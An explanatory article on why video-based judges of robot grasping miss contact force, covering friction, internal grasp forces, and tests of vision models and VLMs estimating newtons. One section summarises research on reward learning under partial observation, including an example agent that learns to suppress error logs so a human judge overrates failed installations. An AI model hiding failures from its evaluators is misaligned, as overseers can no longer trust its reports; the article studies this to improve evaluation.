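# Contact forces that cameras do not show when robot manipulation is judged

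## How robot manipulation is judged from video, and which failures involve force

In robot manipulation, a robot uses a gripper or a hand to grasp, move and fit together objects. After each attempt, a person or a program has to judge whether it succeeded, increasingly from a video recording. Suppose a robot lifts a stiff cup twice. Its two fingers each press on the cup with 2 newtons the first time, roughly the weight of a 200-gram object, and with 20 newtons the second time. Both times the cup rises along the same path, stays upright and comes down on the same spot, so the two recordings look alike. A viewer could not tell from them which lift would have been safe for a ripe peach.

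*GIFT* (Sarusi, 2026) measured a milder version of this case. Sarusi trained two policies (programs that turn a robot's observations into movements) on the same human demonstrations of grasping and holding a plastic cup. One policy received estimates of fingertip force, and the other received zeros in their place. Each held the cup in all 25 of its attempts, so their success counts were identical. But the median grip was 1.20 newtons for the policy with force inputs and 2.55 newtons for the one without. The ratio is about two rather than ten, and the absolute values are approximate because Sarusi estimated force from the current in the hand's motors. A single operator recorded the outcomes without blinding. The comparison between the policies is more reliable than the absolute values because the same instrument measured both.

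### Who judges, and what each judge receives

A judge is anything that gives a verdict on a manipulation attempt. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 methods of judging and sorts them by where the judgment comes from: people, written rules, learned models, or signals inside the policy itself, such as its uncertainty about the next action. Across these groups, the survey finds that the fewer resources a verdict takes, and the earlier and more often an engineer can get one, the less a high score reveals about the task.

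People may judge robot manipulation by comparing two recordings and picking the better one, drawing a curve of progress along a video's timeline, or standing by to take over the controls when the robot is about to go wrong. In RoboArena, a shared testing scheme for robot policies, an evaluator sets a task and several undisclosed policies attempt it on the same robot. The evaluator then scores each attempt from 0 to 100 and writes a short reason for preferring one attempt to another. According to *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), those reasons can concern the stability of the grasp or a contact that looked unsafe. Unlike a reviewer watching silent video, an evaluator on site can also hear a crack, or pick the object up afterwards and turn it over.

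Human time is scarce. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a benchmark of 2,197 recorded attempts, notes that researchers typically compare policies on only 20 to 30 real trials, too few to tell with statistical confidence which policy is better.

A written rule takes almost no effort to apply once the data it needs are available. In simulation it is often a true-or-false check on the final state, such as whether the cup stands on the shelf. Both cup lifts pass this kind of check. An engineer could add a force limit, but applying it would require measuring the force.

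Much of the recent growth is in learned judges. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, so an engineer can show it a recording and ask whether the robot followed the instruction. Navasardyan and colleagues gave each VLM they tested the instruction and the video clip or, if the model could not take video, 32 evenly spaced still frames. For a 30-second clip that is about one frame per second, and an object can slip and settle again between two frames. A success classifier returns only success or failure, usually with a probability. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) turns a VLM into a success classifier that takes the instruction, ten frames of the attempt and the final frame from any other camera that was running.

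A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour, and the scores are used to train a policy. Tian and colleagues describe the typical input as the instruction plus colour images from two cameras, one overlooking the scene and one on the robot's wrist. The output is a number for every moment of the attempt. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 114 such methods by what they estimate. Some estimate whether the task is done or how far along it is, and others estimate which of two attempts is better or how much time remains. A last group combines several of these estimates. A few methods also take in the robot's own joint positions or commands.

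The judges most relevant here are camera-based and receive only images or video and the task instruction. Researchers sometimes choose this limit even when other sensor data are available. Four of the fourteen collections behind FailBench include force-torque or audio recordings, but Navasardyan and colleagues left these recordings out because engineers deploy such judges with vision alone.

Human and learned judges are also not fully independent, because human verdicts become training data for cheaper judges, as Wan and colleagues describe. If the human judges could not tell a light grip from a heavy one, a model trained on their labels has no example of the difference.

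### Where the verdict goes

Navasardyan and colleagues list four common uses for a verdict. It can serve as the reward in training, making the policy more likely to repeat behavior that scored well. It can filter data, selecting which recorded attempts the next policy learns from. It can also rank competing policies or trigger another try by a working robot. The researchers observe that in all four uses, engineers treat the verdict as ground truth and rarely examine the judge beforehand.

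If the two cup lifts earn the same reward, nothing in training favours the light grip. Training may even drift toward the heavy one, since a robot that squeezes hard drops fewer cups. A data filter keeps both recordings, so the next policy is trained to imitate the heavy grip too. Many of today's policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and an instruction and output motions. They cannot tell from recordings without force data that one of the two examples was rough. The policies tie in a ranking by success rate, as Sarusi's would have. And a robot that retries only after a failure verdict will carry on, whatever the squeeze did to the object.

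Some of these uses need better judgment than others. Ranking and filtering only require whole attempts to be put in the right order. Liang and colleagues argue that training against a score is more demanding, because optimisation moves the policy toward behaviour where the score no longer reflects how well the task was done. A judge without access to force can produce this mismatch, which does the most harm when the judge's verdict is used as a reward.

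### The forces at a contact

The force between a finger and a cup has two parts. The normal force is the finger's push perpendicular to the cup's surface. The shear force runs along the surface and carries the cup's weight when two fingers hold it from the sides. Some sensors measure only one of the two. The glove Sarusi used to record human demonstrations measures only normal force, so it misses the shear that matters for slip.

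Friction connects the two parts. In the simplest model, two dry surfaces stay put as long as the shear force does not exceed the normal force multiplied by a friction coefficient, a number that depends on the pair of materials. Grip force is the normal force with which the fingers squeeze an object between them. For a cup at rest between two fingers that share its weight equally, the condition is

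grip force ≥ weight ÷ (2 × friction coefficient).

A 150-gram cup weighs about 1.5 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 1.5 newtons, so the light grip of 2 newtons holds with a little to spare, and the grip of 20 newtons is more than thirteen times what the cup needs. If the cup is wet and the coefficient drops to 0.3, the required force rises to 2.5 newtons and the light grip fails. Whether the cup is held or dropped thus depends on grip force and friction, neither of which is visible on video.

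Contacts also twist objects, so the full load at a point, called a wrench, consists of three forces, one along each axis in space, and three torques, one around each axis. The wrench matters most in contact-rich tasks, such as inserting a plug, where the outcome depends on how surfaces press, slide or lock together.

Two kinds of instrument measure these quantities directly. One is the force-torque sensor, which usually sits between the arm and the gripper and measures the net force and torque passing through it. The fingers push against each other, so their squeeze cancels out at the wrist, as Yuan, Yi and colleagues (2026) note in *VTAM*. The sensor therefore registers the weight of a cup or a collision with the table, but not the grip force.

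A tactile sensor on the surface of the finger measures where and how strongly the object presses on it. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile-Force Alignment in Vision-Language-Action Models for Force-aware Manipulation*, value it because it captures the pattern of pressure and sliding across the contact, which a single net force does not show.

### Four failures that involve force

Excessive force means that the robot presses or squeezes harder than the object, the task or the robot itself allows, whether or not anything breaks. Twenty newtons, for example, is far too much for a peach but ordinary for a steel bolt.

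Slip occurs when the object slides against the fingers. It starts before the object visibly moves, with incipient slip, in which part of the contact area slides while the rest still holds. The object may then drop, or the grip may catch it in time. If the grip catches it, the final scene shows no sign that the robot nearly failed.

Crushing means that contact force permanently deforms or breaks the object in a way that shows on the outside. Yuan and colleagues, for example, had a robot carry potato chips to a plate and counted broken chips as failures, along with missed or dropped ones.

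Latent damage is harm that is present after the attempt but not yet visible from outside, such as a bruise under a fruit's skin or a crack inside a ceramic part.

Slip usually comes from too little grip for the friction available, and the other failures from too much force, so a robot cannot avoid them all just by using more force or just by using less. For some objects, the range of forces that works is narrow. In *VisForce* (2026), a policy that received its target force in visual form lifted an egg in 70% of trials and a toothpaste tube in 80%. The better of two comparison methods, which received the target as text, lifted the egg in 40% and the tube in 20%.

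| Failure | In the image during the attempt | Just after | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive force | Usually nothing if object and fingers are stiff; some bending or denting if either is soft | Nothing, unless it left a mark | Nothing, unless it caused damage |
| Slip | Sliding or tilting, if it is large enough and the contact is in view; incipient slip is generally too small and lies under the finger | A dropped or displaced object; nothing if the grip caught it | Nothing, unless a fall caused damage |
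| Crushing | Collapse or breakage, if that side faces a camera | A dent, crack or leak, again only on a visible side | The same damage, sometimes worse |
| Latent damage | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps discoloration, a leak or a part that breaks in use; an internal crack may never show |

A camera-based judge can rarely use the evidence in the last column, because the recording stops when the attempt ends. By the time a bruise darkens, the verdict is already in a training set or a ranking. To use that later evidence, someone has to keep track of which object came from which attempt and look at it again.

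### Missing force and a blocked view

Video can fail to show whether a robot succeeded for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The first is that something, most often the gripper, blocks the camera's view of the decisive event. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a gripper that follows the intended path but closes just above a chip. From a poor angle, the chip seems to be between its fingers. A second camera at table height would show that the gripper missed.

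Liang and colleagues tested this remedy. They labelled each camera view of real robot attempts by whether it showed enough to judge the task. Nearly every judge they compared on paired views scored lower when the view showed too little. They then gave five judges built for several cameras a poor main view and two other views, and all five did better than with a single good view.

Cameras cannot record how hard the gripper squeezes the stiff cup, even when nothing blocks the view. With cameras all around the cup and a transparent gripper, the recordings of the two lifts would still show the same cup in the same places. In *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026) compare a refrigerator and a cabinet, whose doors can swing open along similar paths but require different forces because of friction and resistance that are hard to see. They also found that most of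 the vision models they examined register when contact occurs but not how strong it is. *Ego2X* (2026) reports that, without tactile sensors, colour video from one camera cannot uniquely determine the internal grasp force in newtons.

Soft objects, such as a flexible gripper finger or a fruit, deform under load, so their shape shows some of the force on them. *A Model-based Visual Contact Localization and Force Sensing System* (2026) estimates grasp force from how a flexible gripper deforms on camera. Some errors occurred because an object touching the upper part of the fingers covered points that the system tracks. Others occurred when the object touched the lower part, because more of the load went into strain inside the material, which did not show in the outer shape. Another camera angle could recover the covered points but would not show the internal strain.

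Another camera can fix a blocked view, but missing force information requires a different kind of measurement. A judge that could report whether it lacked a clear view or force information would help an engineer choose between them. None of the 27 judges that Liang and colleagues evaluated had a way to report that the evidence was insufficient. When they asked models to compare two moments of an attempt from views that did not show the task, most still reported progress.

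## Why different contact forces can produce the same video

The mechanics of holding a cup explain why no camera angle reveals how hard a robot squeezes it.

### Holding and squeezing

Suppose two opposed fingers hold a 0.3-kilogram cup in the air. It weighs about 2.9 newtons, its mass m times the gravitational acceleration g (9.8 metres per second squared). With N for the grip force and μ for the friction coefficient, the condition for holding it is again

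N ≥ mg ÷ (2μ).

For μ = 0.5 the threshold is about 2.9 newtons. Grips of 4 newtons and 30 newtons both exceed it. Static friction only matches the load, so the harder grip does not push the cup upward. At 30 newtons the two contacts together could carry 30 newtons of shear, but they carry only the 2.9 newtons that the cup weighs.

If the robot accelerates the cup upward at a rate a, the condition becomes N ≥ m(g + a) ÷ (2μ). The 4-newton grip then slips at accelerations above about 3.5 metres per second squared, and the 30-newton grip only above about 90. A viewer who knows the mass and the friction can therefore calculate a minimum grip force from a quick lift without slip. A robot could even shake the cup to find out which of the two grips it has. But an attempt in which nothing slips doesn't reveal the maximum force the grip could have had, which the viewer would need to judge whether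 it was excessive.

The squeeze does not affect the cup's motion because the two squeezing forces cancel. The left finger pushes the cup to the right with a force N, and the right finger pushes it to the left with the same force. These forces sum to zero whether N is 4 or 30 newtons, and because they act along the same line, they produce no net torque. By Newton's laws, the motion depends only on the net force and torque, so it determines the sum of the finger forces but not the strength of the squeeze. A force-torque sensor at the wrist cannot measure the squeeze for the same reason.

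The same holds for hands with more fingers. Engineers write all the contact forces as a list f and multiply it by a grasp matrix G, which encodes where the contacts lie, to get the net wrench on the object, w = Gf. Adding any set of forces for which Gf = 0, called internal forces, leaves the motion unchanged. If each fingertip applies a force but no twist, there is one independent internal force with two fingertips, the squeeze. There are generally three with three fingertips and nine with five. *Dexterous manipulation*, a study of how people hold an object between thumb and index finger, defines grasp force as the internal part that prevents slip and causes no motion.

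Measurements also show this cancellation. Pham, Kheddar and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Force Sensing from Vision*, used a depth camera, which records distance as well as colour, to film people moving a box fitted with force sensors. They then computed the smallest finger forces that could explain the motion. The forces measured under individual fingers were higher than these minimums, but the net forces agreed. People grip things harder than they need to, partly to prevent slipping, and the extra force had not changed how the box moved.

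### Stiffness and frame rate

A force that does not move an object can still deform it. In the simplest model, the depth of the dent is the force divided by the stiffness. For example, if a ceramic mug had a stiffness of 1,000,000 newtons per metre at the contact, a 30-newton grip would press the wall in by 0.03 millimetres and a 4-newton grip by 0.004 millimetres. If one pixel covers half a millimetre, the two dents would differ by about a twentieth of a pixel.

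A paper cup with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre would compress by 4 millimetres under the 4-newton grip, or eight pixels in the video. At 30 newtons the formula predicts 30 millimetres, but it no longer applies because the cup would already have collapsed, which anyone watching would notice.

Between these cases, the difference between the two grips reaches one pixel at a stiffness of about 52,000 newtons per metre. Software that tracks a surface to a tenth of a pixel would raise this limit tenfold but still not detect the difference on the mug. A closer camera would also raise the limit, as long as the finger did not cover the dent.

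Video can also miss brief events between frames. At 30 frames per second, frames are 33 milliseconds apart, so with very short exposures, about 85% of impacts lasting 5 milliseconds would fall entirely between two frames. Longer exposures catch more of these impacts, but only as blur. Pham and colleagues noted that most commercial depth cameras of the time ran at 30 to 60 frames per second, and models often receive far fewer frames than the camera records. Tristram and colleagues sampled their video at 7.5 frames per second, or one frame every 133 milliseconds.

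The frames on either side of an impact show how much the object's speed changed. That determines the force multiplied by the time it acted, but not the force itself. Suppose the robot sets the 0.3-kilogram cup down at 0.2 metres per second. Stopping it takes 0.06 newton-seconds, which could be an average net force of 12 newtons over 5 milliseconds on a hard table, or 2 newtons over 30 milliseconds on a soft mat. Both impacts fit between two frames. Whether the glaze chips depends largely on the peak force, which the change in speed does not determine.

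### Equal recordings get equal scores

If two attempts produce the same recording under the same instruction, a camera-based judge receives the same input for both, so any fixed scoring rule gives them the same score. This applies whether the judge is a person, a VLM of any size or a reward model trained on millions of attempts. A judge with some randomness may score the two attempts differently, but the probability of any given score is the same for both.

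So a more capable judge cannot recover the difference between 4 and 30 newtons if the recordings are the same. It needs another input.

Real recordings never match pixel for pixel. Some differences, such as sensor noise and lighting flicker, are unrelated to grip force and don't help in judging it. Others might help, since a gripper set to squeeze hard may close faster or jolt the cup slightly as it closes. The argument holds exactly for identical recordings and weakens as these signs of force become clearer. How clear they are has to be measured.

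### Evidence that separates the two grips

Visible deformation is the most direct evidence of contact force. A viewer who knows the stiffness of a soft object or finger pad can multiply it by the depth of the dent to get the force. If the assumed stiffness is 20% too high, the calculated force will also be 20% too high. A microphone may pick up a crack that happens between frames or on the far side of the object. But a mug that withstands 30 newtons makes no cracking sound, and video recorded without audio would not capture one anyway.

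Prior knowledge, such as recognising an egg or knowing how a certain gripper usually behaves, can make a viewer's estimate of the force more accurate on average. But it can't distinguish a light grip from a heavy one if the recordings match and the viewer knows the same things about both attempts.

Pham and colleagues used this kind of knowledge by training neural networks on recordings of six people handling the box, to predict how much surplus force a person would typically add. Adding the predicted surplus brought the force estimates within about 10% of the sensor readings on average. The method also worked well for a person who was not in the training data, because people have similar gripping habits. When the networks were trained on only one grasp and tested on another, the error rose to about 15%. A robot policy still in training has no such settled gripping habits for a network to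 learn.

More recent methods have the same limit. *HOForce* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the forces of human fingertips from one depth camera, given each object's shape, mass and friction. Its estimates of normal force differ from tactile readings by about 1 newton on average. Wang, Du and colleagues point out that two opposing fingertips could squeeze harder with the same net force and torque, so each estimate is only one of the physically possible answers. *TactoHand* (2026) chooses among the possible answers by favouring forces that are small, change smoothly over time and act where the hand is closest to the object. A method with such a preference would estimate the same forces for the 4-newton lift and the 30-newton lift.

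Knowing the task may be less help in predicting contact force than one would expect. Tristram and colleagues predicted contact force in a large robot dataset from the average force for each task, without using the video. Their predictions were less accurate than a single average for all contacts.

Any information that differs between the attempts would distinguish them, even if it never appeared on camera. A log of the grip force that the robot commanded is an obvious candidate, but many datasets lack one. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (2026) attributes this to the systems people use to control robots remotely when recording demonstrations. Most of these systems let the person command only open or closed, or a width between the fingers, which makes it difficult to capture how hard the person meant to squeeze.

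### What training on such verdicts rewards

Now suppose that one cup in ten is damp, with a friction coefficient of 0.3. A damp cup needs a grip of at least 4.9 newtons. A policy that always grips with 4 newtons drops the damp cups and succeeds in 90% of its attempts. A policy that always grips with 30 newtons lifts every cup. A camera-based judge that gives 1 for a clean lift and 0 for a drop gives the policies average scores of 0.9 and 1.0, so training favours the heavy grip.

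Suppose further that the robot's owner values a gentle lift at 1, a 30-newton lift at only 0.2 because it risks damage, and a drop at 0. The true averages are then 0.9 for the light grip and 0.2 for the heavy one. Even a judge that gave every clean lift only 0.6, in case the grip was too hard, would score the light grip at 0.54 and the heavy one at 0.6. The heavy grip scores higher as long as the judge gives a clean lift a higher score than a drop.

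Squeezing hard tires people's muscles and can break fragile objects such as eggs, and Pham and colleagues cite studies in which people limit their grip for both reasons. Training a policy on verdicts from video penalizes hard squeezing only if an engineer adds a penalty for it to the reward or the squeeze does visible harm.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out the general case for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of attempts, and a program fits a reward to their choices and trains a policy on it. In the researchers' model, the person sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges by the expected value under that belief:

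judged value of a recording = the sum, over all attempts that might lie behind it, of (belief in that attempt, given the recording) × (true value of that attempt).

Standard training treats the judged value as the true value, so it favours the policy whose attempts look best on average. Lang and colleagues prove that if this policy is worse than the truly best policy, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the trained policy has at least one of two faults relative to the best one. In deceptive inflation, the judge overestimates the trained policy by more on average than the best policy, and the trained policy's judged value is higher. In overjustification, the judge underestimates the trained policy by less on average than the best policy, but the trained policy's true value is lower. A robot that spent several seconds turning each cup in front of the camera to show that the cup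 was intact could be overjustifying.

In the damp cups example, the 30-newton policy shows deceptive inflation. The judge that gives every clean lift a 1 overestimates that policy by 0.8 but does not overestimate the 4-newton policy. The definition only compares averages, so it does not require any intention to deceive.

The worked examples in *When Your AIs Deceive You* come from software. In one, an agent installs two packages and a person sees only the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a log without any message could mean that the agent hid a failed installation or never attempted it. If the person thinks a hidden failure is unlikely enough, the agent learns during training to hide errors.

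Lang and colleagues show that accounting for what the person could not see during training sometimes fixes the problem. But even unlimited comparisons and an exact model of the person's beliefs may not be enough to determine which reward the person has in mind. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the comparisons reveal only an average value for the two outcomes. The same is true of the light and heavy lifts. In four small tests where standard training did not find the best policy, taking the person's beliefs into account found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. They attribute the remaining failure to the ambiguity in the comparisons.

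The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that can observe everything, but many robot policies can sense force no better than their judges can. These policies can still learn to close the gripper further. The problem would also disappear if the judge knew exactly which policy was running and reasoned perfectly about its effects, a case that Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. The theorem does not predict stronger grips in particular. That part of the argument comes from friction, because a grip that is too weak visibly drops the cup, while one that is too strong may leave no visible sign.

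### Whether grips get stronger in practice

The drift toward stronger grips is a prediction. No published experiment appears to have trained a policy on verdicts based only on video and measured its grip force before and after training.

The closest support comes from *TAC-LOCO* (2026), which trains a controller for a four-legged robot that grasps objects. Removing the reward term that discourages unnecessary force left the success rate unchanged but raised the average contact force from 13.11 to 24.76 newtons. *TAC-LOCO* concludes that without this term, the policy secures success by gripping conservatively. This fits the incentive argument, but the reward used hand-designed terms, and no judge watched a video. Other terms also helped keep the grip light. When the force term was kept but the terms for slip and for keeping hold of the object were removed, the average force rose to 25.74 newtons.

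*VTLA-RL* (2026), by contrast, found that a harder grip does not always mean fewer failures. It trained a policy with touch sensing on demonstrations, then improved it with reinforcement learning in simulation. The success rate rose, while the average grip force in successful attempts changed little. It also compared policies trained on gentle and firm demonstrations, with the gentle force about half the firm one. For some object weights, the gentle policy did as well as the firm one or better. However, these policies used touch sensing, and a policy that relies on cameras has less information for finding a grip that is just firm enough.

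Policies can also learn to grip hard without any reward. Sarusi measured the doubled grip force in a policy that had no force inputs and learned by imitating demonstrations, with a training objective that did not include force. Sarusi attributes the extra force to the lack of any input indicating when the grip was sufficient.

Without force information, operators can grip some objects too hard and others too lightly. For *RUMI* (2026), operators recorded simulated demonstrations with a controller that blocks their fingers when the gripper makes contact. When the researchers switched this cue off, the force on a fragile bulb rose to 18.46 newtons, and the policy trained on those demonstrations exceeded the bulb's breaking point in every attempt. The force on a transformer, which needs a firm grip to keep it from slipping, fell to 15.83 newtons. A judge that sees the transformer slip would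 push the policy toward a firmer grip, but it would have no reason to push for a lighter grip on the bulb unless the bulb visibly broke in the video.

Hard grips sometimes fail visibly, which should limit any drift toward them. In *Feel the Force* (2025), a gripper that could only open or close twisted off and lifted a bottle cap in 11 of 15 attempts by holding it firmly. It often used too much force, and some failures were easy to see, such as lifting the whole bottle with the cap. Training also cannot change how hard such a gripper squeezes. The prediction therefore applies mainly to stiff objects that can take the extra force without visible harm, and to grippers whose force the policy can change.

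## How much contact force can be inferred from video

A camera cannot record how hard a robot squeezes a stiff cup, but other contact forces have visible effects. A push can set an object in motion, and a soft gripper finger bends under load. How much a program can infer about force from these effects depends largely on whether it was trained to estimate force and on what information it has about the objects.

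### A test of models trained without force

Tristram and colleagues examined general-purpose vision models that neither receive nor predict force measurements. They count 13 models, and their main results list 16 trained versions. The set includes image models, video models, vision-language models, vision-language-action models and world models, which predict how a scene will develop. Engineers build judges such as Chen's RoboJev from models like these.

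The test requires video with synchronised force measurements, which Tristram's team took from two collections. *Hoi!* (Engelbracht, Zurbrügg and colleagues, 2025) contains recordings of people opening and closing drawers, doors and kitchen appliances. The team used those in which people held a gripper with a force-torque sensor, filmed by one camera on the person's head and another on the gripper. *RH20T* (2023) shows robots performing more than 140 tasks under remote human control. All seven of its robot set-ups measure force and torque, but only one has tactile sensors on the fingertips. The evaluation covered about 130 contacts from *Hoi!* and 6,600 from *RH20T*, so the *RH20T* results are statistically more precise.

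In both collections, the models had to predict the strength of the net force at the wrist. The opposing forces from two squeezing fingers cancel out there, so the study does not test whether a model can infer grip force from video. Net force should be easier to infer, because it can change how things move.

The researchers left each model unchanged, or "frozen", and trained only a small readout on top of it. A vision model divides an image into patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers, called features. The readout multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The highest total among all patches, converted to newtons, is the predicted force:

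predicted force = the highest value, among all patches, of (w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + b).

The weights w and the constant b are the same for every patch, and training adjusts them so that the predictions match the measured force as closely as possible. Because the readout takes the highest total, it can find the patch where the contact happens without anyone marking it.

The researchers kept three questions apart:

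- *When is there force?* AUROC is the probability that a random moment of contact gets a higher predicted force than a random moment without contact. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A moment counts as contact if the measured force is at least 2 newtons.
- *How does the force change?* The within-episode correlation measures how closely the predicted force rises and falls with the measured force during one contact, regardless of scale. A perfect match is 1, and 0 means no relation.
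- *How large is the force?* R² is the share of the variance in contact force that the predictions explain. At 0 they are no more accurate than always answering the average contact force, and below 0 they are less accurate.

| Measure | Furniture recordings, gripper camera | Robot recordings | Reference without video, robot recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.72 to 0.92 | 0.71 to 0.76 | 0.68 |
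| Within-episode correlation | 0.15 to 0.53 | 0.03 to 0.20 | 0.02 |
| R² | −0.20 to 0.17 | −0.02 to 0.13 | −0.21 |

### Contact is easier to see than its strength

In the furniture recordings, two models that process only single images reached AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.92 on gripper-camera images, about as high as the best video model, presumably because a still frame already shows whether the gripper is on a handle.

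The scores for the robot recordings are less impressive than they look, because 105 of the 109 test tasks also occurred in training and a model could detect many contacts just by recognising the task. Tristram and colleagues used task averages, in some versions adjusted for elapsed time, as a reference without video. This reference reached an AUROC of 0.68, which is about two thirds of the best model's advantage over chance. But it hardly followed the force within a contact, so task recognition doesn't explain the models' correlations.

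V-JEPA 2.1, a video model that learned by predicting the features of hidden parts of a clip, followed changes in force best. Its correlation was 0.53 on the furniture recordings and 0.20 on the robot recordings. Much of the 0.53 came from the start and end of contact. When the researchers counted only moments with at least 2 newtons of force, the correlation fell to 0.27 for V-JEPA 2.1 and from 0.41 to 0.13 for DINOv3, a single-image model.

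On the robot recordings, the models tracked strong contacts much better than weak ones. The best correlation was 0.48 for contacts that peaked above 20 newtons, but no model exceeded 0.04 for contacts that peaked below 5 newtons, which were 45% of the total. A difference of a newton or two in this range can determine whether a fragile object breaks.

V-JEPA also recovered the size of the force best, but it explained only 17% of the variance on the furniture recordings and 13% on the robot recordings. At 17%, the typical (root-mean-square) error is only about 9% smaller than the error from always predicting the average force. With video from the camera on the person's head, every model did worse than always predicting the average.

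The models' errors were largest for the strongest forces. In the top tenth of forces, even the best models in the main results were off by more than 6 newtons on average in the furniture recordings and by at least 9.6 newtons in the robot recordings. A constant prediction was off by 10.9 and 16.5 newtons respectively, so the models did infer something about force from the video. But nearly all of them predicted too narrow a range of forces. During one sustained push that peaked at 19.6 newtons, no model predicted more than 7. A judge that relied on such predictions would often miss excessive force.

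Camera position also mattered. On average, every model did better with the gripper camera, but the better camera varied between individual contacts. During a push of 20.9 newtons, V-JEPA predicted 18.2 newtons from the head camera and 6.4 from the gripper camera. During another contact of 17.0 newtons, it predicted 4.5 from the head camera and 9.0 from the gripper camera.

### Model size, robot data and force labels

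V-JEPA, which has about 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored higher than world models with up to 14 billion.

Training on robot data rarely helped either. Tristram and colleagues compared four robot-trained models with their base models, and three showed no measurable difference. The fourth, a world model called DreamZero, tracked force better than its base model on the furniture recordings (0.46 against 0.35) but not on the robot recordings (0.15 against 0.18). DreamZero also processes video in a different order from its base model, so the gain may not come from the robot data. The VLAs did worst, and the researchers suggest that a policy can learn to imitate a demonstrated motion without representing the force behind it.

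The researchers fine-tuned V-JEPA on the robot recordings, adding about 15 million adjustable parameters and using the force measurements as the training target. This raised the correlation at the model's final layer from 0.19 to 0.33 and R² from 0.10 to 0.23. The test used the same kind of video as before, so the video contained more information about force than the original model's features made available.

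The researchers then applied the fine-tuned model and its readout to the furniture recordings without retraining. From the gripper camera, the correlation was 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the original model. Neither model predicted the size of the force. R² was far below zero for both because the readout was still fitted to the typical forces in the robot recordings, which came from different sensors and robots. When the researchers trained a new readout on the furniture recordings, the correlation at the final layer rose from 0.43 to 0.52, but any gain in R² was within the margin of error. The original model had already reached 0.53 at its best intermediate layer, so on the furniture recordings fine-tuning mainly made the final layer as informative as that one. Results from the head camera did not improve.

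An engineer might therefore be able to reuse such a model on a new robot to see when force rises and falls. To check the force against a limit in newtons, the engineer would need force measurements from that robot.

### What a simple readout can show

If a readout predicts force well, the features must contain information about force, or about something that accompanies it. The features are computed from the pixels, so the pixels must contain that information too. If the readout fails, the pixels may lack the information, the model may have discarded it, or the features may hold it in a form that a weighted sum cannot use. The scores are therefore a lower limit on how much of this information the video contains.

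Tristram and colleagues checked whether the readout was the main obstacle. Even after they rescaled the frozen models' predictions to best fit the test data, R² was at most 0.19 on the furniture recordings and 0.14 on the robot recordings. They also tried a more flexible readout with about 4.3 million parameters, using the head camera and the final layers of the image and video models. It raised V-JEPA's R² from −0.14 to 0.07, but R² stayed negative for every other model. These results make it less likely that the simple readout missed a lot of usable information. But the furniture recordings provided less than an hour of training data, and a flexible readout might find more with a larger dataset.

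At low forces, the readouts predicted force less accurately than a constant value would, because they reacted to the approaching gripper and to motion without contact.

### Asking a VLM for newtons

An engineer who uses a VLM as a judge usually asks it a question instead of training a readout. Tristram and colleagues tried this with four models. They showed each model 16 head-camera frames from each of 131 contacts and asked for the peak force in newtons. The prompt described the set-up but gave no examples or scale. Always answering with the typical peak from the training recordings would have been off by 6.7 newtons on average.

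OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was best at ranking the contacts by force, with a correlation of 0.46 between its answers and the measured peaks. But it overestimated almost every peak and was off by 11.2 newtons on average. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the lowest average error, 5.7 newtons, but a correlation of only 0.09, so its answers were plausible but had little relation to the measured peaks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 0 newtons for 77 of the 131 contacts. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave a usable answer for only 94 contacts, and 75 of those answers were either 5 or 10 newtons.

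Astra's answers could help rank attempts, and a few measured examples in the prompt might correct their scale. Claude's answers would look better to an engineer who checked only the average error, but they would be nearly useless for telling gentle contact from rough contact.

### Estimators that use motion

Programs designed to estimate force can do better because their designers supply information that the video lacks. The method of Pham and colleagues needs the object's shape, mass, mass distribution and friction, and the geometry of the person's hand. It also needs a calibrated depth camera and the direction of gravity.

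The method first tracks the hand and the object in three dimensions and finds where the fingers touch. It then calculates the object's acceleration, and from that the net force and torque that the fingers must supply. For a box moving without rotation, the required net force is

net contact force = mass × (acceleration − gravity),

where acceleration and gravity are vectors, so a box at rest needs an upward force equal to its weight. From this net force, the method derives the minimum finger forces, to which it adds the typical human surplus.

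Small tracking errors grow when a program calculates acceleration, because it has to compare positions over very short times. Pham and colleagues reduced the spread of the error from 1.7 metres per second squared with a simple calculation to 0.9 with a more robust one, which is equivalent to about 0.27 newtons of net force on a 0.3-kilogram cup. Their estimates of where the fingers touched had a spread of about 6 millimetres, which added a spread of about 1.5 newtons to the estimated finger forces. When the hand hid a finger from the camera, the method assumed the finger had stayed where it was last visible. The researchers note that this fails when a person repositions or slides a finger.

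The average error of about 10% was measured under fairly favorable conditions. The test object was a plain box, and the heaviest new load was only 10% heavier than those in the training data. The researchers also trained the networks only on moments when the net force from video and the net force from the sensors agreed to within 1.5 newtons. *Hand-Object Contact Force Estimation From Markerless Visual Tracking*, a 2017 journal follow-up by Pham, Kyriazis and colleagues, describes the results as forces compatible with both the observations and the way humans naturally handle objects. A robot may not handle objects the same way, so a judge could rely more on such a method's estimate of net force than on its estimate of the squeeze.

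### Estimators that use skin

A bare hand changes visibly when it presses on something. Pham and colleagues describe earlier systems that estimate fingertip force from the colour of the fingernail and the skin around it. These systems need calibration for each person and a close view of the nails.

*PressureVision* (2022) takes a single colour image of a whole hand on a flat surface and maps the pressure that each part of the hand exerts. The researchers trained its network on images paired with pressure measurements. It also performed well on people not seen in training, which suggests that different people's hands show pressure in similar ways. It did poorly on parts of the hand that the camera could not see. *HOPE* (2026) lists the visual cues as skin deformation, colour changes, hand pose and shadows.

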